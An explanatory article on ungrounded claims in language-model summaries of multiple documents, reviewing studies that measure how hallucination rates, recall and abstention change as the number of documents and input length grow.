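# Ungrounded claims in AI summaries of many documents: how they are detected and what longer input does to them

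## What is an ungrounded claim in a summary of many documents?

An ungrounded claim is a statement in a summary that the source documents, alone or together, do not support, even if it is true. Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT, sometimes make such claims when they summarize a set of documents. Researchers usually call this content hallucination, and they use faithfulness to mean how closely a summary keeps to its sources. Ungrounded claims are hard to notice because people ask for a summary mainly to avoid reading the originals. *From Single to Multi* (Belem, Maekawa and colleagues, 2024) lists several uses for summaries of many documents, including diagnosing patients from their records, building legal arguments from linked precedents and screening job applicants. Researchers disagree about whether ungrounded claims become more common as the number of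 documents grows, partly because they count different things.

### How a model writes a summary

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, pieces that average about three quarters of an English word. Its context window is the largest number of tokens it can take into account at once. The documents, the instructions and the summary written so far must all fit in this window. Five reports of 3,000 words each take up roughly 20,000 tokens.

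In the simplest set-up, software joins the documents into one string with markers between them. The model then assigns a probability to every possible next token, given that string and the summary so far. The software picks a token, adds it to the summary and repeats until the summary ends. *Do Multi-Document Summarization Models Synthesize?* (DeYoung, Martinez and colleagues, 2023) describes this set-up formally. Each step uses p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x), where x is the joined documents and yₜ is the summary token at position t.

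Nothing in this loop compares a finished sentence with the passage it came from. Training does not necessarily correct for this either. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) observed in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* that most summarization systems of the time learned to give high probability to the words of a human-written reference summary, an objective that need not reward faithfulness. A model can give a phrase high probability because the documents contain it or because similar texts usually do.

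Multi-document summarization means writing one summary of several texts. Belem and colleagues define the task as producing a summary of N documents that is grounded in those documents and meets all K given conditions, such as a topic or a length limit. They measure content in insights, which are units of information, often one bullet point each.

Several texts on one subject will repeat, complement and sometimes contradict one another. A news summarization prompt in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) gives a fair idea of how a good summary handles this. Under that prompt, the summary should state each shared fact once, in its most complete form, and include details that only some of the articles contain. Where articles conflict on an important fact, such as a death toll, the summary should give both versions with a brief attribution.

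### Unsupported and false are different things

Maynez and colleagues count a summary as hallucinated if any part of it lacks support in the input document. Their definition allows paraphrase and anything a reader can infer from the document. It does not depend on whether a claim is true, so supported and unsupported claims can each be true or false.

*Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (Cao, Dong and Cheung, 2021) gives the example of a news article in which "Mr Juncker" addresses the European Parliament about asylum seekers. A summary stating that Mr Juncker spoke to the parliament would be supported and true. The model in the paper instead wrote "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker". His title and first name are correct, but neither appears in the article, so those words are true but unsupported.

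Qi, Cao and colleagues (2025) created an unsupported and false claim in *Evaluating LLMs' Assessment of Mixed-Context Hallucination Through the Lens of Summarization* by adding "a city in America" to a mention of Belfast in a summary. The remaining combination, supported and false, occurs when the source is wrong. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) imagine a document that places the 2024 Summer Olympics in Cape Town. A summary that repeats this is faithful to the document but false. If a model answers "Paris" from the same document, the city is correct but the claim is ungrounded.

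Qi and colleagues assume that their news articles are correct, which rules out claims that are supported by the source but false. This assumption is reasonable for one article, but it fails when two sources contradict each other, because at least one of them must be wrong.

The number of false statements also can't be used to estimate the number of ungrounded ones. Maynez and colleagues had annotators check one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles. More than 70% of the machine-written summaries contained unsupported content, and over 90% of the material added from outside the article was erroneous. Cao and colleagues later labelled 2,838 names, dates, numbers and similar items in summaries by a newer model. Of these, 441 were unsupported but true, and 421 were unsupported and either false or impossible to confirm. The models are long obsolete and the two teams counted different units, but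 the gap between their results is wide enough to show that the proportion of unsupported content that is false varies.

Maynez and colleagues found no consensus among researchers on whether a harmless true addition should count as an error, and they favoured accepting such additions where they improve the summary. Cao and colleagues agree that background facts can help a reader. The case for the strict definition depends on the summary's purpose. Someone who reads a digest of inspection reports wants to know what the inspectors found, and a true fact from elsewhere would seem to have the inspectors' authority even though they never reported it.

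Support is also more practical to check than truth, because it requires only the documents. Checking truth requires an outside authority, which Bang and colleagues call difficult to define and at times controversial. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), for instance, reports error rates from a grading model with web access. Those rates measure factual correctness, so a model could improve on them while still adding true facts that are not in its user's documents.

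### Five hospital inspection reports

Suppose that inspectors visit five hospitals, A to E, and write one report on each. At A, B and C they find a shortage of nurses. At D they find a broken scanner. The reports on D and E do not mention nurse numbers, and none of the five mentions medicine supplies. A health official asks a model for a single summary, which might contain any of these claims:

| Claim in the summary | Support in the five reports | Type |
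|---|---|---|
| "Three of the five reports describe nurse shortages." | Yes, from the five together | Correct combined claim |
| "Hospitals lack nurses." | Only for A, B and C | Overgeneralization |
| "Hospital B has a broken scanner." | None; the scanner is at D | Fact moved to the wrong hospital |
| "Medicine supplies were disrupted." | None | Invention |

The combined claim is grounded although no single report contains it. To confirm it, a reader must check all five reports, including D and E, to be sure that the count is not four. DeYoung and colleagues call this synthesis. Each document has a value, here 1 for a nurse shortage and 0 otherwise, and the summary should convey an aggregate of those values, here a sum of three. They studied two cases, the average verdict of film critics and the balance of evidence from clinical trials. For the films, the sentiment of human-written summaries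 tracked the critics' overall score with an R² of 0.70, where 1 would be a perfect fit. GPT-4 reached 0.81, and the other models tested, all smaller, ranged from 0.16 to 0.61.

Small changes of wording can make such a claim go beyond its evidence. "Only three of the five hospitals are short of nurses" sounds like the same statement, but it implies that D and E have enough, which the reports don't cover. *SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026), a collection of tests for hallucination detectors, classes this as unsupported detail. One of its examples is a restaurant description that treats an amenity as absent because the data did not specify it.

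Huang and Lane define overgeneralization as changing the strength, scope or certainty of a claim that the source does support, often without adding a new fact. "Hospitals lack nurses" overgeneralizes by dropping the number. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, call a sentence of this form a generic, a term from linguistics. "Children like sweets", for example, can mean some children, most or all. This makes generics hard to grade, because a charitable reader can take "hospitals" to mean "some hospitals", a claim that three reports support. Peters and Chin-Yee avoid the difficulty by asking only whether the summary is broader than the original text.

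By that test, the error was very common in some models of early 2025. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion, meaning a generic, a finding stated in the present tense or a recommendation. LLaMA 3.3 70B included one in 89 of its summaries of those abstracts, and in 93 when the prompt asked it to avoid inaccuracies. With the same request, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's count fell from 31 to 24. *Generics in science communication* (2026) offers a possible explanation. The two leading models in that study interpreted generics more broadly than scientific writers may intend, and so may write conclusions that are too broad.

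Attributing a fact to the wrong hospital is an example of what Huang and Lane call misattribution, which covers applying facts about one entity to another and merging separate cases. The sources mention both Hospital B and a broken scanner, and only the link between them is wrong, so someone who searches the reports for the key words will find all of them.

An invention is a claim with no basis in any of the source reports. The invented sentence "Medicine supplies were disrupted" is easy to believe because hospital inspection reports often contain sentences like it. Maynez and colleagues (2020) call such additions extrinsic hallucinations and use "intrinsic" for distortions of material that is in the source. Bang and colleagues (2025) redefine "intrinsic" to include anything the input does not support, so the same sentence is extrinsic under the 2020 definitions and intrinsic under the 2025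 ones. Because the labels conflict, plain names such as "invention" are safer. Other studies define errors differently again. Belem and colleagues, for example, also count off-topic and uninformative statements.

Invention, overgeneralization and misattribution can all occur in a summary of a single document. A model can invent a medicine shortage that is not in the report, or turn two understaffed wards at hospital A into "hospital A lacks nurses". It can also misattribute a fact when the document covers several cases. Cao and colleagues found summaries that attached a number from an article to a different event in the same article. Only a summary of two or more documents can carry a fact from one document into another, miscount how many sources agree, or hide a disagreement between them.

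Guan (2026), in *Attributable by Construction*, gives the example of two articles, one reporting 30 people killed and the other 47. A summary that gives only 47 repeats one source accurately but misrepresents the set. Guan also points out that models asked for a summary with citations tend to cite only the single best document even when several support the claim, so readers can't use the citations to check a claim like "three of five".

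More documents therefore allow kinds of errors that are impossible with one. They also repeat information, which may help, because the model is less likely to overlook the nurse shortage if it appears three times. Which effect is larger has to be measured.

### Three meanings of "more ungrounded claims"

Anyone who compares summaries for ungrounded claims has to specify whether they are measuring the share of claims that are ungrounded, the number of ungrounded claims per summary, or the chance that a summary contains at least one. One measure can fall while another rises. If a short summary has 10 claims and one is ungrounded, the share is 10%. If a longer summary has 50 claims and two are ungrounded, the share falls to 4% but the number doubles. An official who plans to verify each claim cares about the number, while one who forwards the summary unread should care about the chance that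 it contains any ungrounded claim.

All three also depend on how one divides the text. "Hospitals A, B and C lack nurses, and D has a broken scanner" is one sentence that contains four checkable facts. Many researchers therefore split summaries into atomic claims, which each state a single fact, before they count.

The link between share and chance is simple if errors strike independently. Let p be the probability that any one claim is ungrounded and k the number of claims. A claim is sound with probability 1 − p, and all k are sound with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one ungrounded claim is therefore

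1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 2%, the chance of at least one ungrounded claim is 18% for a summary of 10 claims and 64% for one of 50. It passes one half at 35 claims. The chance rises only because the summary contains more claims, since p stays the same. To bring the 50-claim summary down to 18%, p would have to fall to about 0.4%. If a study finds that the share of ungrounded claims stays constant as documents are added, it shows that the summaries are still as likely to be free of such claims only if their length also stayed constant.

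Errors are probably not independent. A model that confuses hospital B with hospital D may attribute several facts in a row to the wrong hospital. For a given share of wrong claims, such clustering lowers the chance that a summary contains at least one error, because the errors are concentrated in fewer summaries. At an average share of 2%, the chance for a 50-claim summary could be anywhere from 2%, if a few summaries are wrong throughout and the rest have no errors, to 100%, if each contains exactly one error. The formula's 64% is a benchmark within that range, and finding the actual figure requires counting how many summaries contain errors.

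Some developers publish both kinds of figure. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart from the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), compares models on factual errors rather than on support from documents. Of the claims gpt-5-main made, 9.6% were incorrect, against 12.7% for the older o3, a reduction of about a quarter. The share of responses with at least one major incorrect claim was 11.6% for gpt-5-main and 22.0% for o3, a reduction of almost half. The second measure leaves out minor errors, so the chart can't be used to test the formula, but it shows how much the size of an improvement depends on the measure.

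## What changes when a model summarizes ten documents instead of two?

In 2024, Belem and colleagues ran the closest thing to a controlled test of how the number of documents affects a summary. They gave five language models sets of two to ten documents and measured the share of each summary that matched nothing on a list of the documents' contents. That share stayed almost flat as the sets grew. However, the summaries left out more of the relevant material, and the models became more likely to write about topics that none of the documents discussed.

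### Documents with a known list of contents

Checking a summary against ten real articles is slow, because someone has to read all ten before calling a claim unsupported. Laban, Fabbri and colleagues (2024), in *Summary of a Haystack*, avoided this by having language models write a list of insights first and then generate documents containing them, so the researchers knew in advance which insights each document held. Their collection, SummHay, covers five news topics, such as the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank, and five kinds of conversation, such as a doctor's appointment.

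For each topic, a model proposed about nine subtopics and wrote a handful of insights for each, for an average of 62 insights per topic. For example, one conversation topic is a study group before an exam, one of its subtopics is "managing stress", and an insight under that subtopic is that a student suggests a 5-minute break after every 25 minutes of studying. The insights had to be specific, usually with a number, a date or a name. To make a document, the team drew insights at random from several subtopics and had a model write about 750 words that included all of them. Each topic has 100 documents, and each insight appears in at least five.

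A model told which insights to include in a document can omit one or add one that belongs elsewhere. Laban and colleagues therefore used a second prompt to check the news articles for both errors, and repeated the repairs up to five times. They generated the conversations one chapter at a time, with one insight per chapter, and moved to the next chapter only after GPT-4o had identified the insight. The remaining mismatches in the news articles were mostly paraphrases and partial details.

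Scoring with this method takes little effort, but the documents are simpler than real ones. They never refer to one another and contain no contradictory insights, so the method can't test whether a summary obscures disagreements between sources.

The list also doesn't cover everything in each document. By Belem and colleagues' averages, a news article contains about seven listed insights, and a conversation of similar length only three or four. The model that wrote the documents filled in the rest, and a summary can correctly report a detail from that text that matches nothing on the list. The team acknowledges this risk but says that most of the false alarms it found by hand came instead from bullets that merged two broad ideas into one.

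### The sets, the prompts and the scoring

Belem and colleagues grouped SummHay documents on the same topic into sets of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10. They paired each set with a subtopic on which at least two insights appeared in two or more of the documents. They sampled 500 sets of each size for news and 500 for conversations, but they could not have drawn 500 different sets of two conversations, because their statistics list only 341 possible ones.

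The team tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2 72B. In one prompt, it asked for all insights on the subtopic, as a list of one-sentence bullets. In a second, it asked only for insights that at least two of the documents mention. Neither prompt specified the number of points, because the team wanted to see how models behave when nobody knows the right number.

Both prompts asked for a "concise and clear" summary. An earlier version set a 300-word limit instead, and most of the models seem to have treated it as a target. Their summaries were up to 200 words longer than the reference lists, and the difference was largest for small sets. Replacing the limit with the request for concision shortened the summaries by 50 to 150 words. A generous word limit may therefore lead to padding in a summary of two short reports.

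Ten of these documents total only about 7,500 words, or between 8,600 and 9,900 tokens. They fit easily into the 16,000-token window of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest of the five models. The results therefore apply to a modest number of short documents and can't be extended to inputs of 200,000 tokens. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) reports that at that length, none of 35 open-weight models had a fabrication rate below 10%.

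The team used another language model, GPT-4o mini, to score the bullets against the listed insights. The model first looked for a bullet that covered each listed insight, then for a listed insight that covered each bullet. It labeled each comparison as full, partial or no coverage, and the worse of the two labels counted. The second comparison matters because a bullet can contain everything in a listed insight and also add a detail that no document supports.

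Two measures come out of this. The hallucination rate is the share of a summary's bullets that match no listed insight. Recall is the share of the listed insights that the summary includes. Take a summary with eight bullets and a list of ten insights, and suppose that five of the bullets each match a different insight:

- hallucination rate = 3 unmatched bullets / 8 bullets = 37.5%
- recall = 5 matched insights / 10 listed insights = 50%

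The team computed recall and the hallucination rate for every summary, then averaged each across summaries. One can change without the other. If more documents add five insights to the list and the model writes the same eight bullets, recall drops to 5/15, or 33%, but the hallucination rate stays at 37.5%.

The judge is itself a language model, so its reliability is open to question. GPT-4o mini and the larger GPT-4o assessed 45,300 listed insights and disagreed in fewer than 3% of cases about whether a summary covered the insight at all, but two models from one company may make the same mistakes. Laban and colleagues had earlier compared GPT-4o with human annotators and found a correlation of 0.72, not far below the 0.77 between the annotators themselves. They also found that model judges overestimated coverage by about 5 points. All of these checks concern recall. For the hallucination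 rate, Belem and colleagues rely on their own reading of more than 700 bullets, which they report agreed strongly with the judge.

### A flat hallucination rate and falling recall

When the prompt asked for all insights on a subtopic, average hallucination rates ranged from about 20% to 45% for news and from 52% to 75% for conversations. Belem and colleagues call the change from two to ten documents marginal, since most models' rates moved by no more than about 5 points in either direction. Gemini 1.5 Flash was the exception, and its rate rose by up to 10 points. Recall generally fell. The team attributes this to summary length, because the number of bullets grew more slowly than the number of relevant insights in the documents. On average, two news articles contained 5.2 insights on the chosen subtopic, and ten contained 9.2.

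The team's appendix gives detailed figures for conversations for three of the models, and these vary more than that description suggests. The rates below are 100% minus the share of bullets that matched an insight on the subtopic.

| Conversations in the set | Listed insights on the subtopic | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 | 62% | 71% | 68% |
| 3 | 3.6 | 60% | 59% | 61% |
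| 4 | 4.5 | 57% | 56% | 58% |
| 5 | 5.0 | 55% | 56% | 57% |
| 10 | 5.9 | 56% | 56% | 61% |

All three models have a lower rate at ten conversations than at two, and GPT-4o's is 15 points lower. Nearly all of that drop occurs between two and three conversations. The longer list of insights to find is a more likely cause than the model becoming more careful. With two conversations, there were only two insights to find. If each has to match a different bullet, a seven-bullet summary that finds both still has five unmatched bullets, a rate of 71%. More conversations make the list longer, which gives the same seven bullets more chances to match an insight.

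Added documents may distract a model and raise its error rate, but they also lengthen the list of relevant insights, which lowers the measured rate. A flat line could therefore mean that neither effect is large or that they roughly cancel. The news sets are less affected because even two articles held about five relevant insights, though their list also nearly doubled between two and ten documents. The experiment gives good evidence against a steep rise in unmatched content over this range. It can't rule out a moderate rise in the share of ungrounded claims, or a rise in their number where summaries grew longer.

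Asking only for insights that several documents share made the summaries shorter, as it should, but raised the hallucination rate by an average of 10.5 points for news and 4.2 for conversations. A user might reasonably expect fewer hallucinations, since a fact that two sources report looks safer than a fact from one, but the models were evidently poor at identifying which facts the documents shared. Recall still declined with the number of documents, by as much as 33%, and most sharply for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

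The number of documents also changes the difficulty of this task. Half of the relevant insights in a pair of news articles appeared in both, while about three quarters of those in a set of ten appeared in at least two. A model that ignored the instruction to list only shared insights and listed every relevant one would therefore have had half its bullets marked wrong on the pairs, but only about a quarter on the sets of ten.

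### What the 75% counts

The top of the range for conversations, 75%, is the share of unmatched bullets in an average summary. *Beyond the Single Document*, a post from Megagon Labs, the company lab where the team did the work, instead describes it as the share of summaries that contain hallucinated content. The share of summaries with at least one unmatched bullet is probably much higher than 75%.

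An unmatched bullet is often not an invention. Two members of the team compared more than 700 bullets from over 150 summaries with the source documents and sorted the errors into four types. When four annotators labeled a sample of 50 examples per type, at least three of them chose the same label about 81% of the time. The hand check covered both news and conversations, but Belem and colleagues give frequencies only for news. The table shows the lowest and highest share among the five models for each type. One bullet can have two errors, so a model's shares can add up to more than 100%.

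| Type of error | What it covers | Prompt for all insights | Prompt for shared insights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformative ("pedantic") | Restates the subtopic, gives an opening or closing remark, or is too generic or too detailed to be useful | 52–79% | 16–53% |
| Against instructions | Off-topic, redundant, or not shared when the prompt asked for shared insights | 23–87% | 71–86% |
| Misrepresented detail | Exaggerates, oversimplifies or overgeneralizes something in a document | 11–36% | 9–17% |
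| Fabrication | Contradicts the documents or has no support in them | 0–9% | 0–2% |

These percentages amount to about nine fabrications among 443 errors. GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo had none, and Gemini 1.5 Flash had four. Most sentences labeled as hallucinations in the study are true but useless, such as "the students discuss several ways to manage stress", or state a correct fact about the wrong subtopic.

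The 0 to 9% is too low, however, because it leaves out overgeneralizations, which are also ungrounded but which the team counts as misrepresented details. With the prompt for all insights, misrepresentations and fabrications together make up about a quarter of the errors. At the news error rates of 20 to 45%, that share would make roughly 5 to 12% of all bullets ungrounded. This is only a rough estimate, because the error rates cover sets of every size and the hand check covered only pairs.

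The errors with the second prompt are harder to classify. Between 59% and 67% of them were insights that only one of the two documents contained. In the hospital example, suppose the official asks only for problems that at least two reports mention, and the summary includes the broken scanner at D. The summary may describe the scanner exactly as the report on D does, but including it implies that a second report mentions it, and none does. Belem and colleagues treat this as a failure to follow instructions, but an official who uses the list to decide which problems are widespread has received an ungrounded claim about the five reports.

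The team also counts partial matches as correct, which makes the models look better by raising recall and lowering the hallucination rate. In one worked example from the judge's prompt, the listed insight is that a doctor asks about a patient's medical history. A bullet in which the patient mentions feeling unwell and knowing of relatives with similar experiences gets partial coverage, although it doesn't mention the doctor asking anything. Counting partial matches shifts the results by about 30% for conversations but by less than 5% for news, where insights contain names and figures that leave less room for loose matches.

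The conversation figures err in both directions, because they count many harmless bullets as errors and many vague ones as correct. They can be used to compare sets of different sizes under the same rules, but not to estimate how often a model makes things up.

The team hand-checked only summaries of two documents because reading long inputs closely is laborious, so the check can't show whether the mix of errors changes as documents are added. Fabrications could have grown from 3% of the errors at two documents to 10% at ten without changing the overall error rate. Hand-labeling a few hundred bullets from the ten-document summaries would settle this.

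For summaries of ten documents, the team used a different, partial test. If an unmatched bullet shared a run of 50 characters with a source, they took that source as the bullet's origin. For three of the five models, the bullets traced this way came slightly more often from the last documents in the input. A bullet that repeats 50 characters of a source is unlikely to be a pure invention, so at least some of the unmatched content at ten documents was also real text in the wrong place. Unmatched bullets were also more common late in a summary, as *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* (2025) reports for summaries of single long documents.

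### Topics that none of the documents mention

In the experiments described so far, the documents always contained something relevant. Belem and colleagues also took 250 document sets and asked the models about a subtopic that fit the theme but appeared in none of the documents. They instructed the models to write "No insights found" in such cases and counted how often they did.

Llama 3.1 70B did best, abstaining on 71% of the news sets. GPT-4o wrote a summary instead of abstaining in up to 44% of cases, and GPT-3.5 Turbo did so for about 79% of the conversation sets. The models abstained less often as the sets grew, and the decline was steep for conversations. Llama was the least affected, dropping by under 8 points.

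This is the study's best evidence that more documents make unsupported output more likely. The correct answer is the same three words at every set size, so the length of the list can't distort the result. The test also resembles ordinary use, since an official who asks for the findings on medicine supplies in five inspection reports may not know that the reports don't cover the subject.

A model can fail to abstain without inventing anything. Asked about medicine supplies, it might invent a disruption, or it might describe the broken scanner at D, which is real but irrelevant. The team did not count these separately. Ten documents contain more related but irrelevant material than two do, which may account for some of the decline in abstentions.

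### Filtering the summaries afterwards

If most errors are off-topic, repetitive or generic bullets, a simple filter might remove them. Belem and colleagues tried four filters on the two-document summaries. One kept only the first five bullets. The other three used a language model to delete bullets that were off-topic, merely restated the subtopic or repeated another bullet.

None of the methods helped much. A score that combines recall with the share of correct bullets changed by at most about 3 points in either direction. Keeping only the first five bullets worked best. For GPT-4o's news summaries, it lowered the hallucination rate by 6.1 points but also lowered recall by 4.7. A strict version of the off-topic filter did worse on the same summaries, lowering the hallucination rate by 1.9 points and recall by 8.6.

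The team suspects that the model behind the filters was poor at recognizing the errors, and notes that many bullets mix new and redundant information, so a filter must keep or discard both. The relative success of the five-bullet cut may not carry over to larger sets. Sets of two news articles averaged 5.2 relevant insights, so five bullets was about the right length. Sets of ten averaged 9.2, so five bullets with one insight each could reach a recall of at most 54%.

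### Newer models, and documents versus length

No one seems to have published a repeat of this experiment with models from 2025 or 2026, and the five models in it are now far behind the best available. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* reports that newer models still write less faithful summaries than humans do, with a statistically significant difference for each of the five it tested, from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Qwen and Kimi families. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of documents.

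For a small newsroom test reported in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025) collected 300 news articles, legal documents and academic papers about the proposed TikTok ban in the United States. They put five questions, from very broad to very specific, to ChatGPT with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Google's NotebookLM. Each tool worked with 10, 100 or 300 of the documents, except that ChatGPT accepted at most 100. Of the 40 responses, 12 contained at least one hallucination. The rate was 40% for both ChatGPT and Gemini, and 13% for NotebookLM, which gives citations with its answers.

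Hagar and colleagues do not break the rates down by number of documents, and five responses per tool at each size would be too few for a meaningful breakdown. They report that ChatGPT and Gemini both made errors at every size they were tested on when answering one question, which asked for a comparison of two named documents. The errors also clustered, with an average of four in each of Gemini's faulty responses.

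The kinds of error are the more useful finding, because they resemble those in the earlier hand check. The tools rarely invented people or numbers, though they fabricated a few quotations. More often they presented a senator's opinion as fact, or claimed without basis that an article was "written for a general audience". One annotator did all the coding, so the exact proportions are uncertain. Still, two studies with different models, documents and definitions both found overstatement more common than outright invention.

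At least one newer model still does worse with more sources. *Parthenon Law* (2026), which describes a system for legal work, reports that GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy fell steadily as the number of source documents for a task increased. Giving the model a short summary of each document did not stop the decline. The summaries did the most harm in tasks such as extracting and comparing facts, where the model relied on them instead of going back to the originals. Accuracy reflects every kind of mistake, so the decline could come from missed facts as easily as from ungrounded claims.

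In that study, as in the one by Belem and colleagues, more documents also meant more text. In *More Documents, Same Length*, Levy, Mazor and colleagues (2025) varied the number of documents while keeping the total length constant. They used questions whose answers require facts from two to four Wikipedia passages. For example, to give the average summer temperature in the state that hosted the 1904 Olympics, a model has to work out that the Games were in St. Louis, that St. Louis is in Missouri, and what Missouri's average summer temperature is. Each question started with 20 passages, most of them related to the subject but useless for the answer. The team removed the useless passages step by step and lengthened the remaining ones with more text from the same Wikipedia pages, keeping the key facts in similar positions.

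Levy and colleagues found that most models did better with fewer documents, by 5 to 10% on average, even when the total amount of text stayed the same. Qwen 2 was unaffected. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2 72B were also tested in the summarization experiment, where the team reported that both models' hallucination rates stayed within about 5 points. The two results are compatible because Levy and colleagues measured how well a short answer overlapped with the correct one. A model can lose points by missing a fact, which in a summary would lower recall without changing the hallucination rate.

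They also replaced the related passages with random ones from Wikipedia. The larger models then improved as the number of documents rose. The confusion seems to come more from related but irrelevant text than from the number of documents. A set of inspection reports or news articles on one event contains a lot of such text, because the documents resemble each other and only some bear on any given point.

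## Do models invent more when the input reaches 100,000 tokens and beyond?

Many models invent more as the input grows this long, but the best ones now invent almost nothing at 200,000 tokens. Most of the open-weight models of 2025, which anyone can download and run, invented answers more often with longer input. One answered 7% of questions about things absent from its documents when the input was short, and 70% at 200,000 tokens. By mid-2026, two leading models stayed below 1% at that length. Nearly all of this evidence comes from question answering. Belem and colleagues found a flat hallucination rate from two to ten documents, but their inputs were much shorter.

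The most detailed measurements are in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, which JV Roig of Kamiwaza AI published in March 2026. Roig asked models about things absent from the documents and measured the fabrication rate, the share of these questions that a model answered instead of replying "Unknown".

### Documents made from a database

Roig's method, RIKER, starts with a database of invented facts. Software makes up names, dates and amounts and records how they relate, such as which landlord rents to which tenant. It then inserts the facts into templates for leases, sales agents' reports and staff evaluations. The templates vary in tone and section order, and some clauses are optional. The same people appear across the documents, so an agent who closed a lease may also have a staff evaluation.

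Unlike the SummHay documents, these contain no text written by a language model. Because every fact comes from the database, a program can score the answers without a human or an LLM judge. The questions fall into three groups:

- Single-document questions ask for a fact from one document, such as the monthly rent in a particular lease.
- Combined questions draw on several documents, for example to count a landlord's leases or add up the rents.
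- Probe questions ask about something that is not there. Some name a landlord who appears in none of the documents. Others ask about a missing clause, such as the pet deposit in a lease that doesn't mention pets.

*Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (Roig, 2025), an earlier study with the same method, reports 110 documents in its 32,000-token set, 369 in its 128,000-token set and 637 in its 200,000-token set. The documents averaged roughly 300 tokens in every set, so the input grew almost entirely because there were more of them. The test therefore can't separate the effect of input length from the effect of document count.

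### Fabrication rates at three lengths

For the March study, Roig tested 35 open-weight models at 32,000 tokens, 26 of them at 128,000 and 11 at 200,000, leaving out models that did not support the longer input. Each model ran eight times at each of four temperatures, a setting that controls how random the choice of the next token is. The table shows the lowest fabrication rate that each of five models reached at any temperature, so a user who hasn't tuned this setting can expect somewhat more fabrication. A dash means Roig did not test the model at that length.

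| Model | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 1.19% | 3.19% | – |
| Qwen3 Next | 7.04% | 7.99% | 10.25% |
| GLM 4.6 | 7.04% | 13.75% | 69.53% |
| GLM 4.7 | 16.27% | 10.42% | 46.73% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.98% | 32.15% | – |

Between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, the rate rose for 19 of the 26 models, and the median change was an increase of about 4 points. Between 32,000 and 200,000 tokens, it rose for all 11 models, with a median increase of about 10 points. Small changes are weak evidence of an effect, because one model's rate differed by 2.4 points between two servers of the same type.

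Qwen3 Next and GLM 4.6 invented answers to the same share of probe questions at 32,000 tokens. At 200,000, one invented answers to about a tenth of them and the other to more than two thirds. A buyer who compared the models only on short inputs could not have predicted this difference. GLM 4.7's rate fell at 128,000 tokens and then almost quintupled with longer input, so testing it only up to 128,000 would have missed the increase.

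Llama 3.1 8B's fabrication rate fell, but its overall accuracy also fell, from 54% to 44%, and it became worse at finding facts that were in the documents. A model that often fails to find information in its input may reply "Unknown" more often to every kind of question, which lowers the fabrication rate without making the model more useful.

Models that answer questions about the documents equally well can also fabricate at very different rates at the same input length. At 32,000 tokens, GLM 4.5 Air and Llama 3.1 70B both answered about 90% of the single-document questions correctly, but GLM 4.5 Air fabricated answers to 3% of the probe questions and Llama to 50%. A test that asks only about facts in the documents would have given them about the same score.

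### Comparing the same models

Roig reports that the lowest fabrication rate among the models was 1.19% at 32,000 tokens, 3.19% at 128,000 and 10.25% at 200,000. The ninefold difference between the first and last rates compares two models, because GLM 4.5 had the lowest rate at the first two lengths and Qwen3 Next at the third. GLM 4.5 does not support 200,000 tokens, so its rate at that length is unknown. Of the seven models below 10% at 32,000 tokens, five did not run at 200,000.

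Eleven models were tested at all three lengths. The lowest rate among them was 7.04% at 32,000 tokens, 7.99% at 128,000 and 10.25% at 200,000. Their average rate rose from 24% to 27% and then to 39%, so most of the increase came after 128,000 tokens. GLM 4.6 and GLM 4.7 account for more than half of the overall increase. Without them, the average rises from 26% at 32,000 tokens to 35% at 200,000.

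The rise is therefore real for these eleven models, but they come from only three families. Seven are versions of Qwen, two are GLM models and two are Llama models. The study left out the leading closed models, which are available only through their developers' services. Roig also works for a company that promotes the benchmark, and notes that nobody had repeated the findings with a different method.

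### An earlier run with fewer questions

The two studies reached sharply conflicting results for Qwen3 Next. In the earlier one, Roig found that the model fabricated most on the shortest input, with rates of 40.9% at 32,000 tokens, 9.6% at 128,000 and 15.2% at 200,000.

Roig attributes the 40.9% mainly to the small number of probe questions at that length. The published percentages imply 11 questions, each asked eight times, so one question could move the rate by 9 points. The March percentages imply 126 probe questions at the same length. The earlier study also used only one temperature, while the March figures are each model's best result from four temperatures, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of 34 points.

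A follow-up test in the earlier study used four sets of 150 probe questions and put Qwen3 Next at 19.9%. Roig says this test used the 128,000-token documents, but the token totals fit the 32,000-token set better. The original figures for the two lengths were 9.6% and 40.9%, both far from the follow-up result.

The small question sets also affect the overall trend. In the earlier study, seven of the 11 models tested at 200,000 tokens fabricated less at that length than at 32,000, whereas in March all 11 fabricated more. The earlier study had more questions at 128,000 and 200,000 tokens, about 30 and 55 respectively, and between those lengths the rate rose for nine of the 11 models, though for two of them by less than a point. The March results deserve more weight because they are based on more questions. GLM 4.6 did very badly in both studies, and its 78.6% fabrication rate at 200,000 tokens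 in the earlier one is too high to be explained by the choice of questions.

### Newer models, and inputs of up to a million tokens

The finding that no model stayed below 10% at 200,000 tokens soon went out of date. *Benchmarking Information Retrieval and LLM Hallucination with RIKER* (Lewis, June 2026) reports results for 91 models at 32,000 tokens, 72 at 128,000 and 54 at 200,000. Lewis works for Signal65, an analysis firm that ran the tests in partnership with Roig's company, so this is not an independent check of the method. The models tested do include a few closed ones from OpenAI.

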